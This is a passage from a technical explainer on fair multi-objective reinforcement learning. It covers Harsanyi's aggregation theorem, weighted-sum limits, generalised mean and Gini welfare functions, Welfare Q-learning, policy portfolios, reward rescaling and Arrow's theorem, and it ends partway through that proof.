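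The gap can change the decision. Suppose the numbers in the table measure well-being, each policy delivers them for certain, and everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being, a function Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also use as an illustration. People with this utility function dislike risk, so they would refuse a bet with even odds of doubling their well-being or losing all of it.

| Policy | Sum of well-being | Sum of utilities |
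|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 9.90 |
| B | 34 | 10.09 |
| C | 33 | 9.95 |

Both columns use equal weights. A utilitarian would choose A, but B has the higher sum of utilities. Choosing B for that reason is an example of prioritarianism, the view that a gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone worse off.

Harsanyi and Sen argued for years about whether von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities measure welfare. Sen, who called these utilities "V-values", wrote that there was "no obligation to talk about V-values only" when discussing welfare. Harsanyi replied that Sen would rank policies by adding up these utilities but refuse to call them welfare, and he described this as a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

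Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues that Harsanyi missed Sen's point but could have answered it well. People can usually say which of two lives is better, but before decision theory, the meaning of "well-being" may not have determined how to compare the sizes of two gains. Similarly, a cube that is "twice as big" could have twice the side length, face area or volume. On this view, Harsanyi was entitled to adopt the scale derived from people's preferences between gambles. If the theorem's premises are true, a weighted form of utilitarianism then follows. Greaves agrees with the critics that the theorem does not establish the unweighted form.

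Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend Harsanyi differently. They start from a utilitarian ranking of outcomes without risk, and assume that it extends to a ranking of lotteries that satisfies the theorem's conditions. Greaves objects that this presupposes a scale of well-being independent of gambles, and that such a scale may not exist.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk argue that the theorem, together with impartiality, ties the group's attitude to inequality to individuals' attitudes to risk. This conclusion is substantive, and it holds whichever scale deserves the name "well-being". The group should add up people's well-being if they are neutral about risks to it, and favour the worse off if they are averse to such risks. Someone who wants the group to be more averse to inequality than its members are to risk has to reject a premise.

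The dispute also affects what a developer can put in a reward vector. The theorem applies to a stakeholder's total reward only if the stakeholder cares only about its expected value. Suppose stakeholder 1 would rather have 9 for certain than an even chance of 0 or 20, which averages 10. The reward is then not stakeholder 1's utility, and Harsanyi's argument does not justify adding it to anyone else's. Sensor readings and star ratings may well fail this condition, so developers who add them up cannot appeal to the theorem until they have checked.

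### Compromises that no weights select

Even with the right entries in the vector, a weighted sum can miss a compromise. For example, an agent might have one state, three actions and two stakeholders. Action x gives a reward of (1, 0), y gives (0, 1), and z gives (0.4, 0.4). With a discount factor of 0.9, repeating one action forever yields ten times its reward, so the three deterministic policies have values of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4).

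If the weights are $w$ and $1-w$, the policies score $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. One of the first two scores is always at least 5, so no weights select (4, 4), even though neither of the other policies dominates it. Someone might still prefer (4, 4). Roijers and colleagues imagine a mine owner who prefers a site with a little of two minerals to a richer site with only one, because the mixed site partly satisfies clients with different interests.

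*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes how this might happen at a delivery company. The company's agent neglects some locations, so the engineers raise the weights on those locations, and the agent starts to neglect others. In the example with three actions, raising $w$ from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the best policy straight from (0, 10) to (10, 0).

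Policy B in the table narrowly avoids the same problem. If it gave stakeholder 3 a reward of 9.5 instead of 10, neither A nor C would dominate it, but it would not be selected under any weights.

### Randomised policies and the occupancy polytope

The limitation looks different if the agent may randomise. Choosing x or y with equal probability at every step earns (5, 5) on average, which is better for both stakeholders than (4, 4). To see what randomisation achieves in general, it helps to describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. This description is its state-action occupancy measure:

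$$d_{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a \mid \pi)$$

Each entry is the share of the agent's time that it spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. The expected total for objective $i$ is then a weighted sum of these shares:

$$V_i^{\pi} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d_{\pi}(s,a)\,r_i(s,a)$$

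We can also recover a policy from the measure. As Alamdari and colleagues explain, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $d_{\pi}(s,a)$ divided by the sum of $d_{\pi}(s,a')$ over all actions $a'$ in $s$.

Not every table of shares is possible, because the agent can spend time in a state only by starting there or moving there. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, the shares must be non-negative and satisfy, for every state,

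$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s \mid s',a')\,d(s',a')$$

These conditions are linear, so the possible measures form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and a finite number of corners. In the one-state example, a measure is the proportions of x, y and z, so the polytope is a triangle whose corners are the three deterministic policies.

Any mixture of two measures in the polytope is also in it. Since value vectors are weighted sums of the shares, any mixture of two achievable value vectors is also achievable, which means the set of achievable value vectors is convex. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality*, Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove this for randomised policies that depend only on the current state, and note that researchers had long believed these sets to be irregular.

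Convexity guarantees that every Pareto-optimal value vector is optimal for some non-negative weights. At any such point, we can place a flat surface that touches the set without cutting into it, and the direction perpendicular to the surface gives the weights. In the example, the Pareto front is the line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). The compromise (5, 5) is on that line and is optimal for equal weights. The vector (4, 4) is below the line, so it is no longer Pareto optimal.

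*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, for any strictly increasing preference, an agent that minimises long-run average costs can reach the best compromise between $K$ objectives by mixing at most $K$ deterministic policies.

Some users may still reject randomness. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that a randomised treatment policy would be hard to explain to medical practitioners, because it leaves part of the decision to a random number generator. An agent can sometimes use memory instead of randomness. If it alternated between x and y, starting with x, it would earn about (5.3, 4.7), but it would have to remember its last action.

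### Why a maximiser still lands on a corner

With equal weights, every point on the line from (10, 0) to (0, 10) scores 5, so all of them are optimal and an algorithm that maximises the weighted sum need not choose (5, 5). Lu and colleagues observe that most reinforcement learning algorithms favour deterministic policies, which are at the corners. Trying different weights does not help, since with weights of 0.51 and 0.49, (10, 0) scores 5.1 and (5, 5) still scores 5.

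The same geometry appears in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), which cites Harsanyi's theorem to justify using weighted sums of people's utilities. The paper assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an action's features, and shows that the possible effects of a model's choices then form a polytope. Unless there are ties, the point with the highest weighted sum of utilities is a corner, which the model approaches as its choices become deterministic.

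Lu and colleagues address this problem by adding a bonus to the reward that is larger when the policy spreads its choices more evenly. Suppose the bonus is 0.05 times the entropy of the policy's choices, a standard measure of how spread out they are. In the example with three actions, equal weights then lead to about (4.9, 4.9), and weights of 0.51 and 0.49 lead to about (5.9, 4.0) instead of (10, 0). However, the agent spends about 6 per cent of its time on z, which makes the result slightly worse than the best compromise. On several simulated robotics tasks, their algorithm based on this idea matched or beat the best existing methods, and its results varied less between training runs than those of other weighted-sum methods.

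In this example, however, the bonus selects the compromise, because the weights alone do not favour it. A group that satisfies Harsanyi's premises cannot prefer (5, 5) to every other point on the line, because any fixed weights either rank one end above it or rank all the points equally. A group with that preference has to give up a premise. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued for giving up independence, on the ground that a fair lottery can be better than any of its possible outcomes.

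## Welfare functions that favour the worse off

A group that prefers (5, 5) to either end of the line from (10, 0) to (0, 10) needs a welfare function that isn't a weighted sum. Many of the candidates belong to one family, the generalised means. For positive utilities $v_1, \ldots, v_n$, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, define the $p$-mean as

$$W_p(\mathbf{v}) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

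where $p$ can be any number up to 1 except 0. Three cases have names:

- With $p = 1$ we get the ordinary average, or utilitarian welfare, which ranks policies as the sum does.
- As $p$ approaches 0 we get the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product. This is Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash, who used the product in his 1950 solution to the bargaining problem.
- As $p$ goes to minus infinity we get the smallest utility, or egalitarian welfare, which some researchers also use to train language models for several groups.

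The lower $p$ is, the more a policy's score depends on whoever gets least. For the three policies that gave the stakeholders (18, 18, 2), (12, 12, 10) and (11, 11, 11), the scores are:

| Policy | $p = 1$ | $p = 0$ | $p = -1$ | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.67 | 8.65 | 4.91 | 2 |
| B | 11.33 | 11.29 | 11.25 | 10 |
| C | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Policy A has the highest sum, B has the highest product (1440, against 1331 for C and 648 for A), and C has the highest minimum. B has the highest $p$-mean for every $p$ between about −6.6 and 0.61, so a developer who prefers B does not have to defend one exact value of $p$. Work on communication networks uses the same family of welfare functions under the name α-fairness. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that α-fairness can be rewritten as a $p$-mean with $p = 1 - \alpha$.

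The generalised Gini function takes a different route. It sorts the utilities from smallest to largest and then takes a weighted sum, with the largest weight on the smallest utility:

$$W_{\text{Gini}}(\mathbf{v}) = w_1 v_{(1)} + w_2 v_{(2)} + \cdots + w_n v_{(n)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \cdots > w_n > 0$$

With weights of 0.45, 0.3 and 0.25, A scores 10.8, B 11.1 and C 11. The earlier weighted sum, which gave stakeholder 3 a weight of 0.45 and the others 0.275 each, produced the same scores. But the Gini function gives its largest weight to whoever is worst off rather than to a fixed stakeholder. If a policy left stakeholder 1 worst off, with 2 points, the 0.45 would move to stakeholder 1. Vamplew and colleagues suggest the Gini function for the upper level of their two-level scheme, where it would sort the stakeholders' personal utilities.

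### Three axioms

Fan and colleagues take three requirements from the literature on fair division. Monotonicity means welfare rises whenever one stakeholder gains and nobody loses. Symmetry means welfare stays the same when two stakeholders swap utilities. The Pigou–Dalton principle means welfare rises when some utility moves from a better-off stakeholder to a worse-off one, as long as the amount is smaller than the gap between them.

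If we could move 5 points from stakeholder 1 to stakeholder 3 under policy A, the scores would be (13, 18, 7). The sum would stay at 38, but the product would rise from 648 to 1638.

| Function | Monotonicity | Symmetry | Pigou–Dalton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum ($p = 1$) | yes | yes | no |
| Any other finite $p$ below 1, including Nash | yes, if all utilities are positive | yes | yes, if all utilities are positive |
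| Minimum | no | yes | no |
| Generalised Gini | yes | yes | yes |

The minimum fails only because it ignores everyone except the worst off. It gives (18, 18, 11) the same value as (11, 11, 11), and it doesn't change when one better-off person transfers utility to another. Breaking ties by comparing the next-smallest utilities, and so on, fixes both faults.

Symmetry and a concern for people at the bottom do not guarantee the third property. For example, suppose a function counts how many stakeholders reach 12 points. Starting from C, moving a point from stakeholder 3 to stakeholder 1 would raise the count from zero to one, even though it makes the distribution less equal. *Fair Policy Optimization* excludes such functions from its framework for a different reason, which is that their steps make them mathematically intractable.

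The condition that utilities be positive matters in practice because, if one stakeholder gets zero utility under every policy, every policy's product is zero and Nash welfare cannot rank them. If rewards are negative, the geometric mean may not exist. Fan and colleagues avoid zeros in their experiments by adding a small constant to each total before taking logarithms.

*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) uses another axiom to single out Nash welfare. It requires the ranking of two policies to depend only on the ratio between each stakeholder's values under them. The paper proves that Nash welfare is the only function that satisfies this axiom together with symmetry, continuity and a form of monotonicity, provided that every state offers at least four actions and that functions which always give the same ranking count as one. The ratio axiom ensures that rescaling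 a person's rewards does not change the ranking, but it is also the easiest of the four to reject. It treats a fall from 2 to 1 exactly like a fall from 200 to 100, which someone who cares about absolute need may not accept.

Mandal and Gan also show that, with $n$ stakeholders, the Nash policy gives each one at least $1/n$ of what that person would get under the egalitarian policy. That is a third for three people and 1 per cent for a hundred. They prove that no better general guarantee is possible.

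### Fair on average or fair every time

The scores so far assume that each policy delivers its rewards for certain. If results vary between episodes, a developer has to decide when to apply the welfare function. Let $\mathbf{G}$ be the list of total rewards in one episode. Expected welfare applies the function to each episode and then averages the results. The welfare of expected returns averages the totals first:

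$$\mathbb{E}\left[W(\mathbf{G})\right] \qquad \text{or} \qquad W\left(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\right)$$

As *gTLO* (2022) notes, the two generally differ when the function is nonlinear. Fan and colleagues illustrate the difference with two stakeholders and Nash welfare. One policy yields (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chance. The other always yields $(0.5 - \varepsilon,\, 0.5 - \varepsilon)$ for some small $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the scores are:

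| Policy | Expected welfare | Welfare of expected returns |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.45, 0.45) for certain | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Fan and colleagues prefer expected welfare because the first policy leaves somebody with nothing in every episode, and they do not want to call it fair just because the losses even out across episodes. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent should instead maximise the welfare of expected returns, because the welfare function is nonlinear and maximising expected welfare therefore cannot guarantee fair treatment.

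Kim and colleagues offer a more practical rule: use expected welfare when a single run of the policy matters most, and the welfare of expected returns when the policy runs many times and rewards accumulate. The welfare of expected returns is suitable only if the same people come back each time. A delivery company that neglects a different street each day still treats its regular customers about equally over a month, but a hospital that allocates organs this way does not treat its patients equally, because a patient passed over today may die before the next allocation.

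Each method gives up one of Harsanyi's premises, as the coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) showed earlier. Expected welfare keeps independence but can rank one option above another when every stakeholder is indifferent between them. It can even go against a unanimous preference. In Fan and colleagues' example, if the rewards are utilities, both stakeholders expect 0.5 from the first policy and 0.45 from the second, but expected welfare selects the second.

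The welfare of expected returns never does that, because it depends only on each stakeholder's expected return. It violates independence instead. Once the coin has landed, the group has an outcome worth 0 and could get back to 0.5 by tossing again. An agent that recalculated after every toss would keep tossing and never hand over the reward, so it has to commit to the first result.

### Diamond's objection

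Peter Diamond's 1967 objection to Harsanyi starts from a similar case. Suppose we can either give an indivisible good to the first of two people outright or toss a coin for it. If it is equally good for either person to end up with the good, independence requires the group to be indifferent between the coin toss and the gift. Diamond thought the coin toss was clearly better because it gives the second person a chance. He accepted independence for an individual's own choices, but held that a society may also care about how it reaches a decision.

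The objection applies to expected welfare as well as to Harsanyi's weighted sum. Expected Nash welfare is 0 both for the coin toss and for always favouring the first person, so an agent that maximises it has no reason to prefer the coin toss. The Nash welfare of expected returns is 0.5 for the coin toss and 0 for always favouring the first person.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that choices on behalf of society are not exempt from the standards of rational choice. The philosopher John Broome developed a more conciliatory reply, which keeps the independence axiom but describes outcomes more fully, so that losing a fair toss and being passed over count as different outcomes. If unfair treatment is itself bad for the person who suffers it, the outright gift leads to a worse outcome than the toss, and a plain sum of well-being ranks the toss higher, as Diamond did.

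A problem with Broome's reply is that, with enough redescription, almost any pattern of choices satisfies independence. To keep the axiom from becoming empty, its defenders need a separate account of what counts as unfair treatment. A reward designer would also need to include in the reward vector whether the people who missed out ever had a chance, before adding up its entries, because a count of deliveries or doses does not record this.

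### Why a fair agent has to remember

Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which breaks a long problem into single steps:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, $s'$. This calculation can ignore earlier rewards because they add the same amount to every option. With a nonlinear welfare function, earlier rewards can change which option is best.

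*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives an example in which the best action depends on what the stakeholders have already received, even when the agent's situation is otherwise the same. The Gini weights are 0.8 for the worse-off stakeholder and 0.2 for the other. Near the end of an episode, the agent can give the two stakeholders (0, 10) or (5, 5). Judged by future rewards alone, these score 2 and 5, so the even split looks fairer. But if the stakeholders have already received (10, 0), the final totals will be (10, 10) or (15, 5), which score 10 and 7, so the agent should choose the uneven reward. If they have received (0, 10) instead, the totals will be (0, 20) or (5, 15), which score 4 and 7, so the agent should choose the even split.

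Vamplew and Foale made the same point for two objectives with a two-step example, and Fan and colleagues use a similar construction to show that the loss can grow with the number of people. One of $n$ users, chosen at random, first receives a reward of 1. The agent then picks one user to leave out and gives everyone else a reward of 1. An agent with memory leaves out the user who has already been rewarded, so Nash welfare is 1. An agent without memory picks that user with probability $1/n$. Otherwise someone gets nothing and Nash welfare is 0, so the agent's expected Nash welfare is $1/n$.

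The remedy is to make the running totals part of the state. Siddique, Li and colleagues then define the reward for each step as the amount by which it raises welfare:

$$\tilde{r} = W(\mathbf{R} + \mathbf{r}) - W(\mathbf{R})$$

Here $\mathbf{R}$ is the list of totals so far and $\mathbf{r}$ is the new reward vector. Over an episode these increases add up to the final welfare minus the starting welfare, so the Bellman equation holds again on the enlarged state. The agent then maximises expected welfare, whereas Siddique and colleagues had argued for maximising the welfare of expected returns.

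Maximising the welfare of expected returns does not require a policy with memory. This welfare depends only on the average totals, and a randomised policy that depends only on the current state can achieve any average that a policy with memory can. The Bellman equation still fails, because the best action in one state depends on the rewards the policy receives in all the others.

Judging fairness may also require remembering more than the totals at the end of an episode. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, compare two ways of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to the first country for two months, then the same to the second. The other sends each country 10,000 a month. Both end at 40,000 each, but people in the second country wait much longer under the first plan. Alamdari and colleagues therefore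 let a developer score fairness at regular intervals, at every step, or after chosen events. Suppose we take the smaller of the two countries' running totals at the end of each month, in thousands of doses, and add these up. The first plan scores 0 + 0 + 20 + 40 = 60 and the second 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 = 100.

### The cost of a long memory

Running totals keep growing, which makes learning harder. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, show that if an algorithm sorts each total into bins of fixed width, the number of bins per person grows in proportion to the length of the episode. The number of combinations of bins grows exponentially with the number of people. They propose discounting past rewards by multiplying each old total by a factor $\gamma_p$ below 1 before adding the new reward. If no single reward exceeds $u_{\max}$,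 the discounted total never exceeds $u_{\max}/(1 - \gamma_p)$, however long the episode lasts.

They tested this with an agent that distributes two resources among ten recipients at every step. Two recipients always draw high benefits from a resource, so an agent that pursues efficiency keeps favouring them. Each agent trained for a million steps, in episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps. Agents with full memory learned fair policies when episodes lasted up to 500 steps. At 10,000 steps they did no better than agents with no memory, while agents with fading memories still learned. A factor of 0.99, which halves the weight of a reward after about 69 steps, worked well for both Nash and egalitarian welfare. A million steps allows only a hundred of the longest episodes, so agents with full memory might have learned fair policies there with more training.

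Forgetting also changes what the agent counts as fair, which Kumar and Yeoh regard as partly an advantage. If Alice is alone for ten rounds and Bob then joins, an agent with full memory may favour Bob until he has caught up, although Alice took nothing from him. But an agent that forgets would also disregard a real injustice that happened long enough ago.

### Why expected Nash welfare is hard to maximise

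Fan and colleagues prove that finding the policy with the highest expected Nash welfare is computationally hard, even with perfect knowledge of the environment. An algorithm that always found this policy efficiently would also solve the problem of dividing indivisible goods among people, which is already known to be hard.

Suppose we have $m$ items to divide among $n$ people, and person $i$ values item $j$ at $u_{ij}$. A person's utility is the sum of the values of the items they receive. Fan and colleagues turn this into a decision process:

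1. Each item is a state, and the agent visits the items one after another.
2. In each state there are $n$ actions, one for giving the item to each person.
3. If the agent gives item $j$ to person $i$, entry $i$ of the reward vector is $u_{ij}$ and the other entries are 0.

By the end of the episode the agent has allocated every item, and the Nash welfare of its totals equals that of the allocation. Randomising doesn't help, because the expected welfare of a random policy is an average over allocations and can't exceed the best of them. A near-optimal policy would therefore give us a near-optimal allocation. Earlier work had shown that finding an allocation within some fixed margin of the best is NP-hard, so finding a policy within that margin is also NP-hard, even though this environment is deterministic.

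The welfare of expected returns is much easier to maximise. Each stakeholder's expected total is a linear function of the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state. The logarithm of the product of these totals is therefore a concave function over the occupancy polytope, and standard methods can maximise it. Mandal and Gan note that the egalitarian and Gini policies are also efficient to compute when the environment is known. In the example of the items, the problem becomes easier because a 50 per cent chance of getting an item now counts as half the item, so the goods are no longer indivisible.

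If the agent has to learn how its environment works, Nash welfare again looks hard to optimise. Mandal and Gan measure the total shortfall from the best policy over all learning episodes. For Nash welfare, their lower bound on this shortfall grows exponentially with the number of stakeholders, whereas their upper bounds for the egalitarian and Gini functions don't depend on that number. However, they score Nash welfare by the raw product, not its $n$th root. With rewards of at most 1 per step and episodes of $H$ steps, the product can be as large as $H^n$, and this scale accounts for much of the exponential growth.

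### Welfare Q-learning

Since an exact solution is out of reach in general, Fan and colleagues adapt Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimated values for every action in every state. In Welfare Q-learning each entry $\mathbf{Q}(s,a)$ is a vector, with one estimated future reward per stakeholder. The agent also keeps a list $\mathbf{R}$ of discounted rewards so far, which starts each episode at zero. At step $c$, counting from 0, it does the following:

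1. It usually takes the action $a$ that maximises $W(\mathbf{R} + \gamma^c\,\mathbf{Q}(s,a))$, the welfare of past and estimated future rewards together. Occasionally it takes a random action to explore.
2. It observes the reward vector $\mathbf{r}$ and the next state $s'$.
3. It finds the action $a^*$ in the next state that maximises $W(\gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s',a^*))$.
4. It moves $\mathbf{Q}(s,a)$ a small distance towards $\mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s',a^*)$.
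5. It adds $\gamma^c\,\mathbf{r}$ to $\mathbf{R}$ and continues from $s'$.

The algorithm takes past rewards into account when it acts (step 1) but not when it learns (step 3), where it assumes that the agent will later choose whatever looks fairest from that point on. The table therefore estimates the rewards of an agent that ignores past rewards, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not guaranteed to be optimal.

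Their argument that the table always converges also has a gap. It requires that two similar tables remain at least as similar after an update, which can fail. Suppose two actions have estimates of (10, 1) and (1, 10), which tie on Nash welfare. A tiny change in either estimate decides which action step 3 selects, and the target in step 4 then jumps from one vector to the other. The table may still often converge in practice, but this argument does not prove that it always does.

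The experiments are more encouraging. Fan and colleagues compared the algorithm with three alternatives: the weighted sum that did best on Nash welfare, a policy that switches at the best fixed interval between policies specialised for each objective, and an agent that uses the same learned table without tracking past rewards. They averaged the results over 50 runs.

In the first environment, a taxi carries one passenger at a time on several routes, and each route is a separate objective. Welfare Q-learning had the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest total reward. The best weighted sum had the highest total reward but the lowest Nash welfare, because no choice of weights made the taxi serve every route. Switching between specialists came close to Welfare Q-learning, probably because a driver can be fair by serving one route for a while and then another. In the second environment,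 an agent gathers gold, gems and swords that appear at random. Switching did less well there, because a specialist in gold walks past a nearby sword. Welfare Q-learning again had the highest Nash welfare, but it learned more slowly as the number of objectives grew.

Both environments are small grids in which a table can list every state. Siddique, Li and Cao instead use neural networks with the Gini function, and test them on problems with two to seven objectives. Agents with a memory of past rewards achieved higher welfare than agents without one, and adding randomised policies usually raised it further.

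To avoid retraining, Siddique, Li and colleagues leave a finished agent unchanged and train a second network to shift its choices towards actions that raise Gini welfare. In a simulation of two endangered species, this protected the scarcer species better than training an agent on Gini welfare from the start. In a harvesting task with four crops, it barely helped the worst crop. A standard agent earned about 700 in total but only 0.01 from its worst crop. Shifting its choices raised the total to 804 and the worst crop to 0.03. Retraining the same kind of agent on Gini welfare lowered the total to 483 but raised the worst crop to 52. With two other learning algorithms, neither approach raised the worst crop above 0.25. An agent trained only on the total may never have learned how to serve the neglected objective, which would leave the second network little to steer it towards.

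### A short list for every value of $p$

All these methods require someone to choose a welfare function first. Kim and colleagues instead look for a small set of policies, which they call a portfolio, that contains a good policy for every $p$ from minus infinity to 1. A portfolio has approximation factor $\alpha$ if, for each $p$, one of its policies achieves at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best possible welfare. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in α-fairness.) The method works for expected welfare and for the welfare of expected returns.

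It uses the fact that, for a fixed list of utilities, the $p$-mean never falls as $p$ rises. Suppose a policy's score at some value $a$ is at least $\alpha$ times the best possible score at a higher value $b$. Between $a$ and $b$ the policy's own score can only be higher than at $a$, and the best possible score can only be lower than at $b$. The policy is therefore good enough for the whole interval, and the algorithm only has to check its ends:

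1. Start at $p_0 = -\ln n / \ln(1/\alpha)$ and find the best policy there. This policy is good enough for every lower $p$ as well.
2. Search for a higher value of $p$ up to which the current policy is still good enough, by repeatedly halving the interval between the values already covered and the upper limit.
3. If that value is below 1, find the best policy there, add it to the portfolio and repeat step 2.

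For the three policies in the running example and $\alpha = 0.9$, the search starts at $p \approx -10.4$ and selects C. C is good enough up to $p \approx 0.82$, where the algorithm adds A, which is good enough for the remaining values of $p$. B is the best policy over a wide range of $p$, but the algorithm never adds it to the portfolio because C's score is within 3 per cent of B's throughout that range.

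The number of policies in the portfolio is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\ln \kappa}{\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest possible reward in a single step divided by the smallest. The proof is short. Except possibly at the last step, the best possible welfare rises by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ from each chosen $p$ to the next. Every total lies between the smallest and largest rewards times the number of steps, so the best possible welfare cannot rise by more than a factor of $\kappa$ overall. That leaves room for only about $2\ln\kappa/\ln(1/\alpha)$ steps. With $\kappa = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, the limit is just under 90 policies. It does not depend on the number of stakeholders, but it does require every reward to be positive.

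Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm in three domains. The first was a version of the taxi environment with four routes, where they trained policies with Welfare Q-learning and scored them by expected welfare. The other two used the welfare of expected returns. The second domain was a simulated natural disaster in which an agency divides aid among 12 clusters of neighbourhoods that differ in income, density and distance from infrastructure. The third drew on a real programme run by ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health messages to mothers by phone. Health workers can call only a few of the women each week, and different reward functions prioritise different social groups.

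The next table compares the portfolios with sets of the same number of policies, chosen either at random or as the best policies for random values of $p$. Each entry is the set's approximation factor.

| Domain | Number of policies | Portfolio | Random values of $p$ | Random policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 1 | 0.706 | 0.647 | 0.534 |
| Disaster aid | 3 | 0.937 | 0.892 | 0.591 |
| Disaster aid | 5 | 1.000 | 0.889 | 0.627 |
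| Health calls | 1 | 0.924 | 0.716 | 0.479 |
| Health calls | 3 | 0.982 | 0.929 | 0.589 |
| Health calls | 7 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.667 |
| Taxi | 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Taxi | 3 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Taxi | 10 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Three to five policies were enough to come within a few per cent of the best in every domain. The taxi results were less regular, and a portfolio of eight policies reached only 0.87. Kim and colleagues attribute this to randomness in training. The taxi's rewards also include zeros and penalties, so the bound on portfolio size does not strictly apply there.

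The search takes the most computation, because the algorithm must find another best policy for every value of $p$ it tries. It did this 62 times to find five policies for disaster aid, 69 times to find seven for the health calls and 144 times to find ten for the taxi. A version that needs less computation fixes the number of attempts in advance and uses each one on the interval that seems worst covered. With 5, 7 and 10 attempts, it reached 0.921, 0.990 and 0.92 respectively.

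In all three domains, the algorithm chose from a finite collection of policies that Kim and colleagues had trained beforehand. A factor of 1.000 means that the portfolio matched the best policies in that collection. The score does not account for fairer policies that might exist outside it.

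## Comparing one person's reward with another's

A portfolio can cover every value of $p$, but it takes each stakeholder's numbers at face value. If a developer learned those numbers by watching what people choose, their size may mean nothing. Suppose we multiply one stakeholder's reward by a positive number $a$ and add a constant $b$ at every step. Each policy's expected total changes from $V$ to

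$$aV + \frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

and the order of the policies stays the same. The stakeholder would make the same choices as before, including choices between gambles. (This assumes that the agent cannot end a run early. If it can, a constant paid at every step changes how long it is worth carrying on.) Alamdari and colleagues conclude that even someone who observed a person's behaviour perfectly could not tell these reward functions apart.

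### What rescaling does to each rule

In the running example, policies A, B and C give the three stakeholders total rewards of (18, 18, 2), (12, 12, 10) and (11, 11, 11). The next table shows which policy wins when we rescale only the third stakeholder's totals. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an extra reward of 10 per step would add the 100 points in the last row.

| Stakeholder 3's totals under A, B and C | Sum | Minimum | Product | Plurality, Borda or majority vote |
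|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 10, 11 | A | C | B | A |
| Multiplied by ten: 20, 100, 110 | C | A | B | A |
| Plus 100: 102, 110, 111 | A | A | A | A |

Multiplying stakeholder 3's reward by ten makes their gain from C outweigh the others' losses, so C now has the largest sum. It also makes stakeholder 3 look better off than the others under every policy, so the minimum depends only on stakeholders 1 and 2. Both prefer A, so A has the highest minimum. Every product becomes ten times larger, so their order doesn't change.

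Adding 100 raises every sum by the same amount, but it changes which option has the largest product because the product depends on proportional changes. Before the addition, going from A to C multiplied stakeholder 3's total by 5.5. Afterwards, the same move raises that total by only 9 per cent.

The same problem arises when the entries are values. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) studies agents that divide their confidence between moral theories. If an agent adds up the theories' scores when one theory's are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second theory has far too much influence.

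### Arrow's theorem

Voting is immune to all this because rescaling does not change anyone's ranking. But voting has to contend with the theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states it with five conditions on a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

1. **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
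2. **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers x to y, so does the group.
4. **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose strict preferences the group always follows.
5. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.

No rule satisfies all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of people (two or more). Majority voting fails the second condition because it can produce cycles. The Borda count fails the fifth. Suppose one voter ranks four options w, x, y, z and two others rank them x, w, y, z. Then x beats w by 8 points to 7. If the first voter moves x to the bottom, x drops to 6 points and w wins, although every voter still ranks w and x in the same order as before.

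The proof relies on the idea of a decisive group. A group is decisive if society prefers one option to another whenever everyone in the group does, whatever anyone else thinks. The group containing everyone is decisive by the Pareto condition. The rest of the proof has two steps.

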